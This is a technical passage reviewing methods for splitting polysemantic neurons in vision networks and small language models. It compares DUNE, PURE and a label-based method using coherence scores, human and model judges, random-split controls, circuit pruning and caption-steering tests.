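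There is no obvious C-Score above which a unit can be said to have a single meaning. A unit's top images could be 50 identical cars and 50 identical cats, with equal weights and the car vectors perpendicular to the cat vectors. Then 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs would have a similarity of 1 and the rest 0, for a score of 49.5. A unit with one broad meaning could easily score lower. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods on the same layer than for deciding whether a subunit is monosemantic.

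### DUNE on a convolutional network and on transformers

ConvNeXtV2-Base is the only convolutional network in the comparison. Bağcı and colleagues split the last linear layer of its fourth stage. This layer does the same calculation at every position, like a 1×1 convolution. The table compares ConvNeXtV2-Base with two vision transformers, DINOv2-B/14, which was trained without labels, and ViT-B/16, which was trained to classify ImageNet images. "Best autoencoder" means the autoencoder that did best on that measure.

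| Network | Measure | Original units | Best autoencoder | DUNE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | C-Score | 9.9 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | SIM@1 | 18.2 | 33.0 | 18.5 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | C-Score | 36.2 | 56.9 | 64.9 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | SIM@1 | 10.5 | 33.0 | 34.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | C-Score | 36.4 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | SIM@1 | 11.3 | 45.1 | 42.9 |

On ConvNeXt V2, splitting more than triples the C-Score but raises SIM@1 by only 0.3, less than the standard deviation of 0.6 across three samples of tokens. All four autoencoders tested on this network have a higher SIM@1. The judges ranked DUNE fourth out of six, behind three of the autoencoders and ahead of the other autoencoder and the original units. The images that most strongly activate each subunit are more alike than those for the original units, at least as the network represents them, but a single concept predicts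 the subunits' activity no better than it predicted the original units' activity.

This comparison covers only one layer of one network, which could be an unfavourable case. But it is the only quantitative evidence about DUNE on a convolutional network, and it is much weaker than the evidence on transformers. It doesn't include a ResNet-50, so it can't show how DUNE performs on the channels that PURE and the label-based method split.

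DUNE does better on the two transformers. On DINOv2-B/14, its C-Score is 8 points higher than the best autoencoder's, and its SIM@1 is about 1 point higher, which is close to the variation between samples. The judges rank it second of twelve, with wins in 66.9% of comparisons. Semi-NMF, a simpler method that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of learned directions with non-negative weights, ranks first with 78.1%. On ViT-B/16, DUNE ranks first with the judges but scores slightly below one autoencoder on SIM@1. That autoencoder's score varies by about 8 points between samples, so it is hard to tell which is better on that measure.

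DUNE's main advantage is that it doesn't change the layer's output, but how much this matters depends on the network. In DINOv2-B/14, replacing the layer's activations with the approximation from the autoencoder with the best C-Score lowers ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 82.9%, and the worst autoencoder lowers it to 77.6%. In ConvNeXt V2, none of the four autoencoders lowers accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, even though their approximations miss 15% to 26% of the variance in the layer's activations. An exact split would therefore add little there for someone who cares only about accuracy, but it might be more useful for tracing how the network computes a particular answer, since the missing variance could matter for that answer.

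### Which measure should one trust?

Bağcı and colleagues repeat the comparison in eight more settings, which cover ConvNeXt V2, other layers, smaller and larger models, and different numbers of subunits. DUNE has the highest C-Score in all eight, but the judges rank it first in only four. Its SIM@1 is lower than that of all four autoencoders on ConvNeXt V2, the large version of DINOv2, and DINOv2-B/14 with about four subunits per unit. The case for DUNE over autoencoders therefore depends a good deal on the C-Score.

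The C-Score has the advantage of using the network's own representation, so it doesn't require the network's similarities to match the ones people see. But a layer that represents cars and cats similarly would give a car-and-cat unit a high score. The score also probably favours DUNE somewhat, which may explain part of DUNE's success on it. DUNE groups firings by their upstream causes, and because the layer's activations are a linear function of the upstream activations, firings with similar causes will tend to have similar activation vectors too.

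Bağcı and colleagues use an outside model, CLIP, to compare the 30 most activating images for each unit in DINOv2-B/14. The average similarity between the images' CLIP embeddings is 59.9 for the original units, 65.5 for the best autoencoder, and 68.0 for DUNE. DUNE's lead over the best autoencoder is 2.5 points, compared with 8 on the C-Score. They also divide each unit's images into two clusters and measure how far apart the clusters are. DUNE and the best autoencoder are practically tied here, and both do much better than the original units. So the subunits seem more coherent than the units they came from, but DUNE's advantage over autoencoders is smaller than the C-Score suggests.

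The judges are also independent of the layer, but they see only the nine images that activate a unit most strongly. If cars activate the invented channel slightly more than cats do, all nine could be cars, and the unit would look coherent to the judges. The ranking is also relative, so a win means only that one grid looked better than another.

The measures can disagree widely, as they do on Semi-NMF. The judges ranked it first on DINOv2-B/14, but its CLIP similarity is 55.9, lower than for the original units. Perhaps its top nine images are coherent and the next twenty-one are not. Showing the judges images from further down the list could test this. On ViT-B/16 the judges ranked Semi-NMF eighth, so its success with them doesn't carry over even to another transformer.

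SIM@1 seems the most informative of the three measures for someone who wants to use a subunit as a detector, because it covers weaker responses as well as the strongest ones. Bağcı and colleagues varied DUNE's clustering settings one at a time on DINOv2-B/14, with about four subunits per unit. The default had the highest C-Score of all the variants (62.7) but the lowest SIM@1 (28.6). Reducing the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 100 lowered the C-Score to 58.0 and raised SIM@1 to 35.6. A user who prefers SIM@1 would therefore probably do better with different settings, and the published defaults may understate what DUNE can do on that measure.

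Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means has a similar effect. With eight subunits per unit, the C-Score falls from 64.9 to 52.7, while SIM@1 rises from 34.1 to 35.6. The judges prefer HDBSCAN. Most of the improvement in SIM@1 over the original units therefore comes from grouping firings by cause rather than from the choice of clustering algorithm. Dividing the weights at random leaves all the scores close to those of the original units, so the subunits must follow the causes.

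The margin ρ has little effect on the C-Score unless it is set to 1. In one test, fixing it for all units at any value from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a C-Score between 61.9 and 64.5. Choosing it automatically gives 62.7, so the main benefit of the automatic choice is convenience. A fixed margin of 1 gives only 50.1, because even a tiny difference between two entries then decides which subunit gets a weight.

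### Stability and cost

A method is hard to rely on if it gives different features each time. Bağcı and colleagues test this by running each method three times on the same DINOv2-B/14 data, pairing the most similar features from different runs, and averaging their cosine similarity. DUNE scores 91.7%. The best autoencoder, a variant designed for stability, scores 86.9%, and the others range from 13.3% to 81.2%.

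An autoencoder starts from random weights, so its results should vary somewhat between runs. DUNE has no random start, and its runs differ only because of tiny rounding errors in the parallel version of HDBSCAN. These errors sometimes change the number of clusters, and the score includes a penalty when this happens. If one run produces five subunits and another six, a similarity of 0.90 drops to 0.73. If rounding errors alone can create or remove a cluster, the data only weakly supported that cluster.

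The comparison with autoencoders is also slightly uneven, because DUNE's subunits can only match others from the same original unit, while an autoencoder's features can match any other feature in the layer. All three runs use the same data and settings, so the score doesn't measure whether DUNE would find the same subunits in a different set of images. That test would matter more to someone who wants to give a subunit a lasting name.

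Splitting the 768 units of one DINOv2-B/14 layer takes 26 to 30 hours on a single A100 GPU, or about two minutes per unit. At that rate, a layer of 2,048 channels would take around three days. Bağcı and colleagues describe their code as unoptimised. It processes units one at a time, and using fewer positions or smaller clusters would make it faster.

This computation is done only once. Afterwards, a batch of 256 images takes 436 milliseconds, compared with 374 in the original network and 408 to 418 with most of the autoencoders. The autoencoder with the best C-Score on this layer takes 1,083 milliseconds because it selects its features one at a time.

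### Mixed results on language models

Bağcı and colleagues also apply DUNE, with its construction unchanged, to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. It produces about 25 to 28 subunits per unit. One Gemma unit that responds to both web styling and conversational prose splits into subunits for, among other things, font settings, dates in error logs, and discussions of the Middle East.

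The scores are less encouraging than these examples. In one Gemma layer, DUNE is best at predicting how strongly a feature responds to new text from a written description of it, scoring 8.3 compared with 7.0 for the best autoencoder. But on a test in which a judge has to find the one passage out of five that doesn't belong, DUNE scores 20.8, hardly better than the original units' 20.3 or the roughly 20 expected from guessing. Other methods score up to 32.3.

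The result depends heavily on which responses count as active. If the four matching passages must reach at least 75% of the subunit's maximum, DUNE's score rises to 38.3, slightly below an autoencoder's 42.6. So a subunit's strongest responses have a recognisable theme, but its weaker ones often don't. A similar difference between strong and weak responses could explain the ConvNeXt V2 result, where the top images become more alike but overall activity remains just as hard to predict. A version of SIM@1 that ignored weak responses could test this.

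### Dense activations, duplicates and wide kernels

The weak responses come from how DUNE divides the weights. A subunit is a weighted sum with no ReLU of its own, and it usually keeps a share of many weights, so it has some non-zero value almost everywhere. DINOv2-B/14 has about 6,100 subunits, and nearly all of them would be active on any token, while most of the autoencoders aim for 20 active features per token. A person trying to explain what the layer does with one image patch could read through 20 features but not 6,100 subunits. With the subunits, they would have to concentrate on the largest values and hope that the others don't matter.

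Some of these values are negative, which makes them harder to interpret. Suppose the invented channel has the inhibitory dog-snout weight of −1.5 from the earlier example. The weight isn't assigned to either subunit alone, so each receives half, or −0.75. On a dog with a snout activation of 2 and the usual edges, both subunits give −1.5. Each value is half of the whole channel's inhibition, so the car subunit's −1.5 isn't evidence against a car in particular. Adding a ReLU to each subunit would remove the negative values, but the subunits would then no longer always add up to the original channel.

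DUNE also splits each unit separately, so different units can produce subunits for the same thing. If a layer spreads its car feature over ten dog channels, as InceptionV1 appears to do on a smaller scale in mixed4d, DUNE might create ten car subunits. Each could look coherent, and all ten would get high C-Scores and good ratings from the judges. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing duplicates by looking for subunits with correlated activities. That would shorten the list a person has to read, but deleting the duplicates from the network would change its output, because each one carries part of a different channel's signal.

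Finally, DUNE's restriction to linear layers and 1×1 convolutions rules out most of the layers in a network such as ResNet-34. The arithmetic would extend fairly easily to 3×3 kernels, which have nine weights to divide for each upstream channel instead of one. It is less clear whether all nine should go to the same subunit. Dividing them separately would let two meanings depend on different parts of the same kernel, but a car shifted one position to the left could then look like a different cause.

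## When do different upstream causes fail to mark different meanings?

PURE, the label-based method and DUNE all treat a channel's causes as evidence of its meanings. For this to work, two things have to be true:

- Different meanings reach the channel through different upstream channels. Otherwise a method will overlook a mixture.
- Different upstream channels signal different meanings. Otherwise a method will split a channel that has only one.

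The papers don't separate the claim that different concepts have different upstream causes from the claim that different causes mark different concepts, although either can be true without the other. Bağcı and colleagues state only that distinct concepts should use different circuits, but they also treat every cluster of causes as a concept, which requires the second claim. Dreyer and colleagues assume that each pure feature has a unique subgraph, which, taken literally, rules out a feature with two circuits. Hesse and colleagues observe that similar concepts should have similar activations in the preceding layer, and infer that different activations indicate different concepts, though they say this holds "predominantly".

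### Dog heads facing left and right

Olah and colleagues describe a four-layer circuit in InceptionV1 that recognises dog heads. Over three layers, one set of channels detects heads and parts of heads that face left, and a mirror-image set detects those that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them. Both then excite channels that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases" and were surprised by it, because the network could simply have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

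As with the car circuit, the evidence comes mainly from the weights, and Olah and colleagues leave weight-editing tests to later work. Bozoukov found a similar pattern when tracing features with sparse autoencoders, in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals lead to a single feature for animal faces.

Suppose a pose-invariant channel has a weight of 1.5 from each of two detectors, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. Each detector has an activation of 2 on its own kind of head and 0 on the other. The contributions are then (3, 0) for a left-facing head and (0, 3) for a right-facing one. Their cosine similarity is 0, even lower than the 0.04 between car and cat in the invented channel. PURE with two clusters would separate the two poses, and DUNE would build a subunit for each if they formed separate clusters.

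Olah and colleagues count this detector as a "real" multifaceted channel rather than a polysemantic one, because its cases are related. An attribution vector doesn't show whether the cases are related. Its values could be the same if the two upstream channels detected cats and cars instead.

The resulting subunits would still have accurate labels, such as "dog head facing left", and someone studying pose might want them. But the channel would wrongly count as polysemantic. Coherence measures would probably not reveal the mistake, since pictures of left-facing heads are more alike than pictures of heads in both poses. A higher C-Score after a split is therefore weak evidence that the original channel had several meanings.

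The real channel may be harder to split than this example suggests. Olah and colleagues mention more direct connections from parts of the head, which bypass the two pathways. If a fur detector contributed 2 in both poses, the similarity would rise to 0.31, and a contribution above 3 would raise it above 0.5. Heads that face the camera might also excite both pathways, producing intermediate vectors such as (1.5, 1.5). With enough of these, HDBSCAN could find one continuous group, whereas k-means would still split the channel. But the inhibition between the pathways probably makes such vectors less common.

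Averaging over a class, as Hesse and colleagues do, usually avoids the error. Any two breeds photographed equally often from each side have the same average, (1.5, 1.5), so their similarity is 1. Only a strong bias toward one side would cause the error. If 80% of one breed's photographs faced left and 80% of another's faced right, the averages would be (2.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 2.4), with a similarity of 0.47. However, averaging avoids the error only by hiding the two causes, and it hides unrelated meanings within a class in the same way.

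One could also split channels freely and check afterwards whether the parts mean the same thing. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues do something like this for language models in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They ignore upstream causes and sort the texts on which a neuron fires strongly into five clusters by meaning. A language model describes each cluster, and similar descriptions indicate a single meaning. Using more clusters improved each neuron's best description but lowered the average quality, because it split coherent patterns across clusters. The same check could merge the parts for left-facing and right-facing dogs, but what counts as one meaning would then depend on the model that writes the descriptions.

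### Too many pictures of one insect

PURE's clusters can also reflect the dataset instead of the channel's meanings. Many of the top images for ResNet-50's channel 614 come from the class "lacewing", an insect with net-like wings, and many of those for channel 1055 come from "buckeye", a kind of nut. Dreyer and colleagues report that the attribution vectors within each class are very close together, and that the resulting clusters don't match the visible content as CLIP measures it.

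An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a channel detects nets and one unrelated thing, and that attribution vectors are points on a line. Lacewing wings are at 0, 20 images of other nets are at 4, and 20 images of the unrelated thing are at 7. K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance from the points to their centres:

| Number of lacewings | Lacewings in one group, everything else in the other | All nets in one group, the unrelated thing in the other |
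| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 90 | 240 |
| 5 | 90 | 64 |

K-means separates the channel's two meanings when the sample includes five lacewing images. With sixty, it puts the lacewings in their own group and combines the other nets with the unrelated meaning, even though the channel hasn't changed.

DUNE uses far more data but may still have the same problem. Each ImageNet class supplies about 2,600 of the tokens in its main experiment, and the minimum cluster size is 1,000, so about 40% of one class's tokens could form a cluster if their causes were sufficiently alike.

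### Cats and cars through the same channels

A different cat-and-car channel might have two upstream channels that each respond to both cats and cars. If their contributions are (2.0, 1.5) for a car and (1.8, 1.6) for a cat, the cosine similarity is 0.997, so the label-based method would assign the channel one meaning. After DUNE scales the vectors to length 1, they are only 0.08 apart, and HDBSCAN would probably find one cluster. PURE would produce two groups if set to two clusters, but they might not be cats and cars. A car at three quarters of the brightness is 0.63 from the bright car, while the bright cat is only 0.22 from it, so k-means could easily group the images by brightness.

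A single cluster therefore doesn't show that a channel has a single meaning. Bağcı and colleagues present unit 37 of DINOv2, for which HDBSCAN finds one cluster, as "already-monosemantic". They may be right, but a unit with several meanings that share the same upstream causes would also produce one cluster.

If cats and cars produced identical activations in the whole upstream layer, no later channel that relied on those activations could respond to them differently. A network that classifies both correctly must therefore represent them differently somewhere. But the difference may be in upstream channels that have zero weight to the channel under study, and the attribution vector leaves those out. Leaving them out was useful for the pictures of cars and cats on lawns, because it removed the grass, but here it can hide the difference between cats and cars.

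Superposition makes partial overlap likely. In the earlier example of two shared channels, A responds to snouts and cars, and B responds to floppy ears and cars. Suppose a channel in the next layer reads both with a weight of 1. Its contributions are (1, 0) for a snout, (0, 1) for a floppy ear, and (1, 1) for a car. The similarity is 0.71 between the car and the snout, and 0 between the snout and the ear. In this one channel, the threshold of 0.5 would wrongly group the car with the snout and wrongly separate the two dog features.

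The evidence from ResNets suggests that visibly different inputs don't usually share the same upstream causes, at least near the end of the network. If most did, it would be hard to explain why PURE's clusters separated pictures almost as well as DINOv2's on ResNet-101. But this result is an average over channels, so it could hide a substantial minority in which such inputs do share causes. The label-based method can't find these channels because it examines only channels whose causes differ. One could instead select channels whose top images CLIP separates into clear groups, and count how many have attribution vectors that don't form separate groups.

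### Would it help to look further back?

If the upstream channels are mixed, one can trace what caused them to fire. In the cat-and-car example, the car's contributions might come from window and wheel channels one layer earlier, and the cat's from whisker and fur channels. Vectors with entries for these earlier channels would cleanly separate cats from cars.

It is not obvious how many layers back to trace a channel's inputs. The earlier channels may be mixed too, and a vector traced back to the pixels is different for every photograph. For dog heads, tracing one layer back separates the two poses. Further back, before the pathways divide, both poses may use the same eye and fur detectors in mirrored positions, in which case a vector with one entry per channel would group them together again. The best depth therefore probably varies between channels, and each extra layer makes the result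 depend more on the choice of attribution method.

Two methods trace concepts over many layers. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) find concepts in each layer without labels and estimate how strongly they are connected. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) work with individual channels. They start with the channels whose activation on a given image ranks in the top 1% across the dataset. They set one of these channels to zero and measure how much the activation of each channel in the next layer drops. A channel joins the circuit if its drop is unusually large and its top images overlap enough with those of the channel before it. They repeat this from each new channel until they find no more connections. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

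To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues removed all the channels in them and measured the effect on the network's output scores for 100 images. In ResNet-50, the average score fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels lowered it only to 15.66, and removing channels from outside the circuits lowered it to 16.12. The circuits therefore contain channels that matter for these images. But they start from the channels that respond most strongly, so removing them should lower the score more than removing random channels. A comparison with equally active channels outside the circuits would be more informative.

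In a study with 33 participants, more than 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than VCC did. This supports the claim that people can make sense of the circuits, but neither result shows whether longer circuits would separate the meanings of a single channel, which Kwon and colleagues don't try to do.

Kwon and colleagues' method may even tend to leave out polysemantic channels. Suppose each channel has 100 top images, and half of those for a cat-and-car channel show cars. A pure whisker detector can then share at most 50 of its top images with that channel, but it could share all 100 with a pure cat detector. Kwon and colleagues recognise that a strict overlap threshold could remove valid connections in models with polysemantic channels, so they set it at the layer's average. This reduces the problem, but a real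 connection to a polysemantic channel could still fall below the average.

### Should a split follow people or the network?

Channel 271 of ResNet-50 responds to triangular dog ears and windmill sails. People see two kinds of object, but the network may detect only one shape, which is roughly the reverse of the dog-head channel. In a similar case, channel 1032 seems to respond to lines that spread outwards from a point, but CLIP groups its images by object. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether a split should follow visual differences or semantic differences "as seen by the model".

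The argument for following the network rather than human categories is that the method is meant to explain what the network computes. If channel 271 detects triangles, splitting it into windmills and dog ears describes a distinction that the channel doesn't make. Someone who read those two labels also wouldn't predict that the channel fires for a paper hat. A method that always reproduced human categories could never reveal that a network groups things in an unfamiliar way.

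One argument for letting human judgment decide what counts as a single meaning is that people have to use the result. Someone checking why a network mistook a windmill for a dog needs to know that both objects excite channel 271, and the label "triangular shape" might not bring either to mind. Splitting channels strictly by their upstream causes would also have the awkward result of dividing the dog-head channel by pose, when the two poses are one concept because people regard them as the same thing. The claim that channel 271 detects triangles is also a human interpretation of a set of pictures, and one would need to test it with other triangles.

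It seems better to decide where to split a channel by what the network computes, and human categories can then help with the labels. Channel 271 would stay whole, with a label such as "triangular shapes, often dog ears or toy windmills". But what the network computes should include what later layers do with the channel. PURE and DUNE don't take this into account when they split a channel, and the label-based method uses a channel's contribution to the class scores only to choose which channels and classes to compare. If later channels use other information to separate cats from cars again, the network still distinguishes them, even though they share a channel. Left-facing and right-facing heads have different upstream causes, but if no later channel separates them, there is little reason to call them two meanings.

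### A feature in fragments

All three methods split one channel at a time, so they can't recover a feature as a single object if a layer spreads it over many channels. In the earlier case of ten dog channels that share the car feature, suppose each contributes 0.3 to a lorry detector in the next layer. A perfect split of one channel gives a subunit that responds only to cars. Switching that subunit off removes only 0.3 of the total contribution of 3.0, even though it looks like the network's car detector.

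Some features may not appear in any split. Suppose a car adds 0.5 to each of 36 channels, and each of these channels reaches 3 for its main meaning. The car's activations form a vector of length 0.5 × √36 = 3, the same length as a feature that adds 3 to a single channel. A later layer could easily detect the car, but in each channel, cars produce activations far below the strongest ones. PURE would miss them, and DUNE, which includes more of the weaker activations, might miss them too.

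Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that combinations of channels encode some concepts, but argue that whatever a single channel encodes could also count as a concept. This is a reasonable defence of studying individual channels, but it means giving up on finding features as Olah and colleagues define them, as directions in the layer's activation space that can involve many channels.

One can try to gather the fragments afterwards. Bağcı and colleagues did this in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. To remove a cake from a description, they asked the model whether the image contained a cake, used gradients to find the subunits that favoured "yes", and suppressed them. They then checked whether the new description left out the cake but kept the other objects, and multiplied the two success rates to get a score out of 100. Setting the chosen subunits to zero gave a score of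 36 when they accounted for 80% of the evidence for "yes", and 39 when they included every subunit that favoured it. A score of 39 could mean that about 62% of the targets disappeared and 62% of the other objects remained. Over several ranges of removal rates, DUNE's subunits kept more of the other objects than the original units or the autoencoders did. Gathering fragments seems useful, but the set has to be chosen again for each concept and still doesn't isolate it cleanly.

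## Does an unchanged output show that a split is faithful?

Hesse et al. and Bağcı et al. both stress that their modified networks compute the same outputs as the originals. This lets a user inspect the parts of a channel without wondering whether the rest of the network now behaves differently. But identical outputs don't show that the parts correspond to separate causes, because any division of the channel's weights, even a meaningless one, preserves the output if the parts add up to the original.

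### Exact sums without separation

Suppose someone divides the invented channel badly. One part gets the window and whisker weights, and the other gets the wheel and fur weights. Each part also gets half the edge weight and half the bias. Its share of the bias, −0.25, cancels its edge contribution in both images.

| Image | Window–whisker part | Wheel–fur part | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
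| Cat | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Cat on a car's bonnet | 3.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |

The two parts add up exactly to the original output, but the split doesn't separate cats from cars. On each image the window–whisker part supplies about 56% of the total and the wheel–fur part about 44%, so both are weaker versions of the original cat-and-car channel.

The window, wheel, whisker and fur weights can be sorted into two groups in eight ways, counting the one that leaves them all together. All eight preserve the output, but only one separates the car weights from the cat weights. A channel with 512 upstream channels, such as one in the last convolution of ResNet-50, can be split in 2⁵¹¹ ways, more than 10¹⁵³.

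Bağcı and colleagues give an example of a method that loses no information but doesn't separate concepts. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes a layer's activations along new perpendicular axes, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. When all the axes are kept, PCA reconstructs DINOv2-B/14's activations exactly and leaves the ImageNet accuracy at 84.3%. But its features score lower than the original units, with 23.4 against 36.2 for coherence (the C-Score) and 9.1 against 10.5 on SIM@1.

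If "faithfulness" means accuracy and reconstruction quality, DUNE and full PCA are both perfectly faithful. In a stricter sense, a split is faithful only if its parts correspond to separate causes that the network itself uses. DUNE may well meet this standard for many units, but its perfect reconstruction isn't evidence that it does.

### Adding before the ReLU

The sum is exact only if the network adds the parts before it applies the ReLU. Parts of 3 and −1 add up to 2, and the ReLU leaves 2 unchanged. If the network rectified each part first, the −1 would become 0 and the total would be 3. In general,

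max(0, x) + max(0, y) ≥ max(0, x + y)

and the two sides are equal unless one part is positive and the other negative. Rectifying the parts separately can therefore only make the channel fire too strongly.

Both weight-splitting methods often produce parts with opposite signs. Batch normalisation also needs care because its shift acts as a bias. Giving each part its own copy of the normalisation would add the whole shift once for every part.

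Comparing the outputs before and after a split is therefore a good test of the implementation, but it can't detect a bad grouping. It would reveal a duplicated bias, a ReLU in the wrong place, or the missing inhibition that probably explains why the label-based method's averages add up to 104% and 105%.

### What does a random split score?

One way to test the grouping is to divide the weights at random and see whether the parts look equally good. Bağcı and colleagues did this on DINOv2-B/14, once with eight parts per unit and once with about four:

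| | C-Score | SIM@1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Random split, four parts | 34.5 | 12.0 |
| DUNE, about four parts | 62.7 | 28.6 |
| Random split, eight parts | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| DUNE, about eight parts | 64.9 | 34.1 |

The comparison with a random split is the best evidence that DUNE's subunits reflect something real about the units. A random split preserves the output just as well and produces a similar number of parts, but it doesn't improve the C-Score. It raises SIM@1 a little, perhaps because a random group sometimes gets most of the weights for one concept by chance. With eight parts, the increase is about an eighth of DUNE's.

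The judges' rankings are less helpful here. They placed the random split fourth of five methods, ahead of one that finds new feature directions by running k-means on raw activations, although that method has a C-Score of 78.6 and about twice the random split's SIM@1.

The control covers only one layer of one transformer. On the convolutional network ConvNeXt V2, DUNE raises SIM@1 by 0.3, whereas random splitting raised it by 1.5 to 2.9 on DINOv2. Grouping by cause may therefore contribute nothing to SIM@1 on ConvNeXt V2. Randomly splitting the same layer would test this with little extra work.

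Beating a random split is also a fairly weak test. Splitting the dog-head detector by pose would probably pass it easily, even though the detector has a single meaning.

### Held-out images, weak firings and repeated runs

Several other checks could distinguish a good grouping from a bad one. The two weight-splitting papers report some of them:

| Check | Label-based method | DUNE |
| --- | --- | --- |
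| Comparison with a random split | Not reported | On one layer of DINOv2 |
| Images not used to make the split | Activations on two classes | Coherence and SIM@1 |
| Weak as well as strong firings | Partly | SIM@1 |
| Repeated runs | Not reported | Three runs on the same data |
| Removal of upstream channels | Only the last set of weights | Only the last set of weights |
| Intervention on a single part | Not reported | Only on sets of subunits |

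Most of these don't apply to the virtual neurons of Dreyer and colleagues, which are only labels for a channel's strongest firings. One could still test a virtual neuron by switching off the upstream channels with the largest entries in its centroid and checking whether the channel stops firing only for that virtual neuron's group.

Held-out images matter because both weight-splitting methods set the margin ρ to make the parts look well separated on the images used for the split. Testing on those same images would make the result look better than it is. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by measuring activations on ImageNet's validation images. For SIM@1, Bağcı and colleagues go further by using one model to estimate which concepts are present when they choose a unit's description, and a different model when they test that description on new images.

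A split that works on strong firings can fail on weak ones. DUNE's car subunit gives 3.6 on the bright car, and its cat subunit gives 0. If every upstream activation falls to a quarter, the whole channel gives 0.525. The car subunit then gives 0.71 and the cat subunit −0.19, or 136% and −36% of the total. The edge contributions have shrunk but the bias hasn't, so the cat subunit's share of the bias no longer cancels its share of the edge contributions. The car subunit's output is still clearly larger, but someone who looked only at strong firings would overestimate how cleanly the two subunits separate.

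DUNE finds similar subunits in repeated runs on the same data. Its average scores also vary little across three different samples of tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the C-Score and 0.9 for SIM@1. This shows that DUNE reliably produces subunits of similar quality, but the subunits themselves could still differ from one sample to the next.

### Removing causes further back

A more direct test is to remove the supposed causes of one meaning and check whether the channel still responds to the other. Switching off the window and wheel channels lowers the invented channel from 3.6 to 0 on the car and leaves it at 3.2 on the cat. These values can be calculated from the attribution vectors, because the channel is a weighted sum, so the test can't fail. The same is true of removing weights in the last step of any circuit. The test is only informative if it removes parts of earlier layers,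 where the signal passes through ReLUs and different concepts may depend on the same channels.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, remove connections all the way back to the pixels. Their starting point is that a circuit diagram, such as the one for InceptionV1's car detector, doesn't show how much of the detector's behaviour would remain if it had only the inputs in the diagram.

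They choose a channel and a set of images, and look for a small set of kernels that reproduces the channel's activations on those images. Each kernel is either left unchanged or set to zero, and there is no retraining, so whatever remains was already in the network. Trying every combination would take too long, so they score each kernel and keep the highest-scoring ones. The score they use most is the size of the kernel's output multiplied by the gradient of the channel under study, averaged over positions and summed over the images. It resembles the attributions in PURE, but it ignores signs and covers every preceding layer.

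Some of the resulting circuits are very small. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, one channel in the third layer depends on 12,864 kernels, but 13 of them are enough to produce activations that correlate highly with the channel's original activations across 2,000 images.

To study polysemantic channels, Hamblin and colleagues clustered each channel's 300 strongest responses by the activations of the channel's own layer. They chose a channel in AlexNet's fifth layer that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They extracted one circuit from the terrier images and another from the cylinder images, keeping between 50% and 0.5% of the kernels. If the channel detected some hidden property that terriers and cylinders share, a circuit that preserved one response should also preserve the other.

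As kernels were removed, the terrier circuit lost the original response to cylinders well before it lost the response to terriers, and the reverse was true of the cylinder circuit. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer, which detects simple things such as edges, but diverged in later layers. A second channel, which responds to monkey faces and written text, gave similar results.

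The study also includes a stricter control than a random division of the weights. Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terriers and cylinders, divided the images into two random halves, and extracted a circuit from each half. The invented channel shows what to expect if one keeps only two of the five connections, along with the bias:

| Images used | Connections kept | Pre-activation on the car (originally 3.6) | Pre-activation on the cat (originally 3.2) |
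| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | Window, wheel | 3.1 | −0.5 |
| Cats | Whisker, fur | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Half of each, either half | Window, whisker | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The random halves should give the same circuit twice, and that circuit should work equally well for both kinds of image. In AlexNet, the two circuits did share most of their kernels and preserved both halves equally well. The pruning procedure itself therefore doesn't cause the separation of terriers from cylinders. The control also shows that the method finds nearly the same circuit from different images, which DUNE's repeated runs don't test.

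This is stronger evidence for separate causes than either weight-splitting paper provides, because the removal covers several layers and the groups of images don't come from attributions. But it comes from only two channels, which Hamblin and colleagues selected because their firings formed clear clusters. They also fine-tuned the network with a penalty that pushes whole kernels towards zero, which lowered its accuracy from 56.6% to 53.0%. The penalty probably makes separate circuits more common than in an ordinary network. Their measure is the absolute difference from the original activation, so it shows that the terrier circuit's response to cylinders is wrong, but not whether it is too weak or too strong.

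Another example from Hamblin and colleagues shows that separate circuits can share one meaning. A channel in AlexNet's fourth layer detects concentric circles. The researchers tested it with quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations, and extracted circuits for two arcs with different orientations. Each circuit kept the response to its own orientation at all sizes and lost the response to other orientations. The two circuits shared less than 10% of their kernels, although a circle detector has only one meaning. Removal can therefore confirm that two causes are separate, but someone still has to judge whether they have different meanings.

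### Removing a concept from a caption

DUNE's best causal evidence is the steering test in which Bağcı and colleagues removed concepts such as cakes from LLaVA-OneVision's image descriptions. They used 2,955 image-concept pairs, with concepts from 37 categories of everyday objects. A language model judged whether the new caption still mentioned the target concept, and a whole-word search counted how many of the other concepts remained. Their utility score multiplies the two rates.

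Setting every subunit that favoured the concept to zero removed 69.1% of the targets and kept 56.3% of the other concepts. Doing the same with the original units removed only 18.9% and kept 77.7%. This comparison favours DUNE, because zero is its best setting but not that of the other methods. Some do better if the intervention pushes the chosen features to negative values, so it is fairer to compare each method's best of the 45 settings tested:

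| Method and setting | Targets removed | Other concepts kept | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original units, best setting | 55.4% | 41.3% | 22.9 |
| Best autoencoder, best setting | 52.9% | 60.4% | 31.9 |
| DUNE, best setting | 69.1% | 56.3% | 38.9 |
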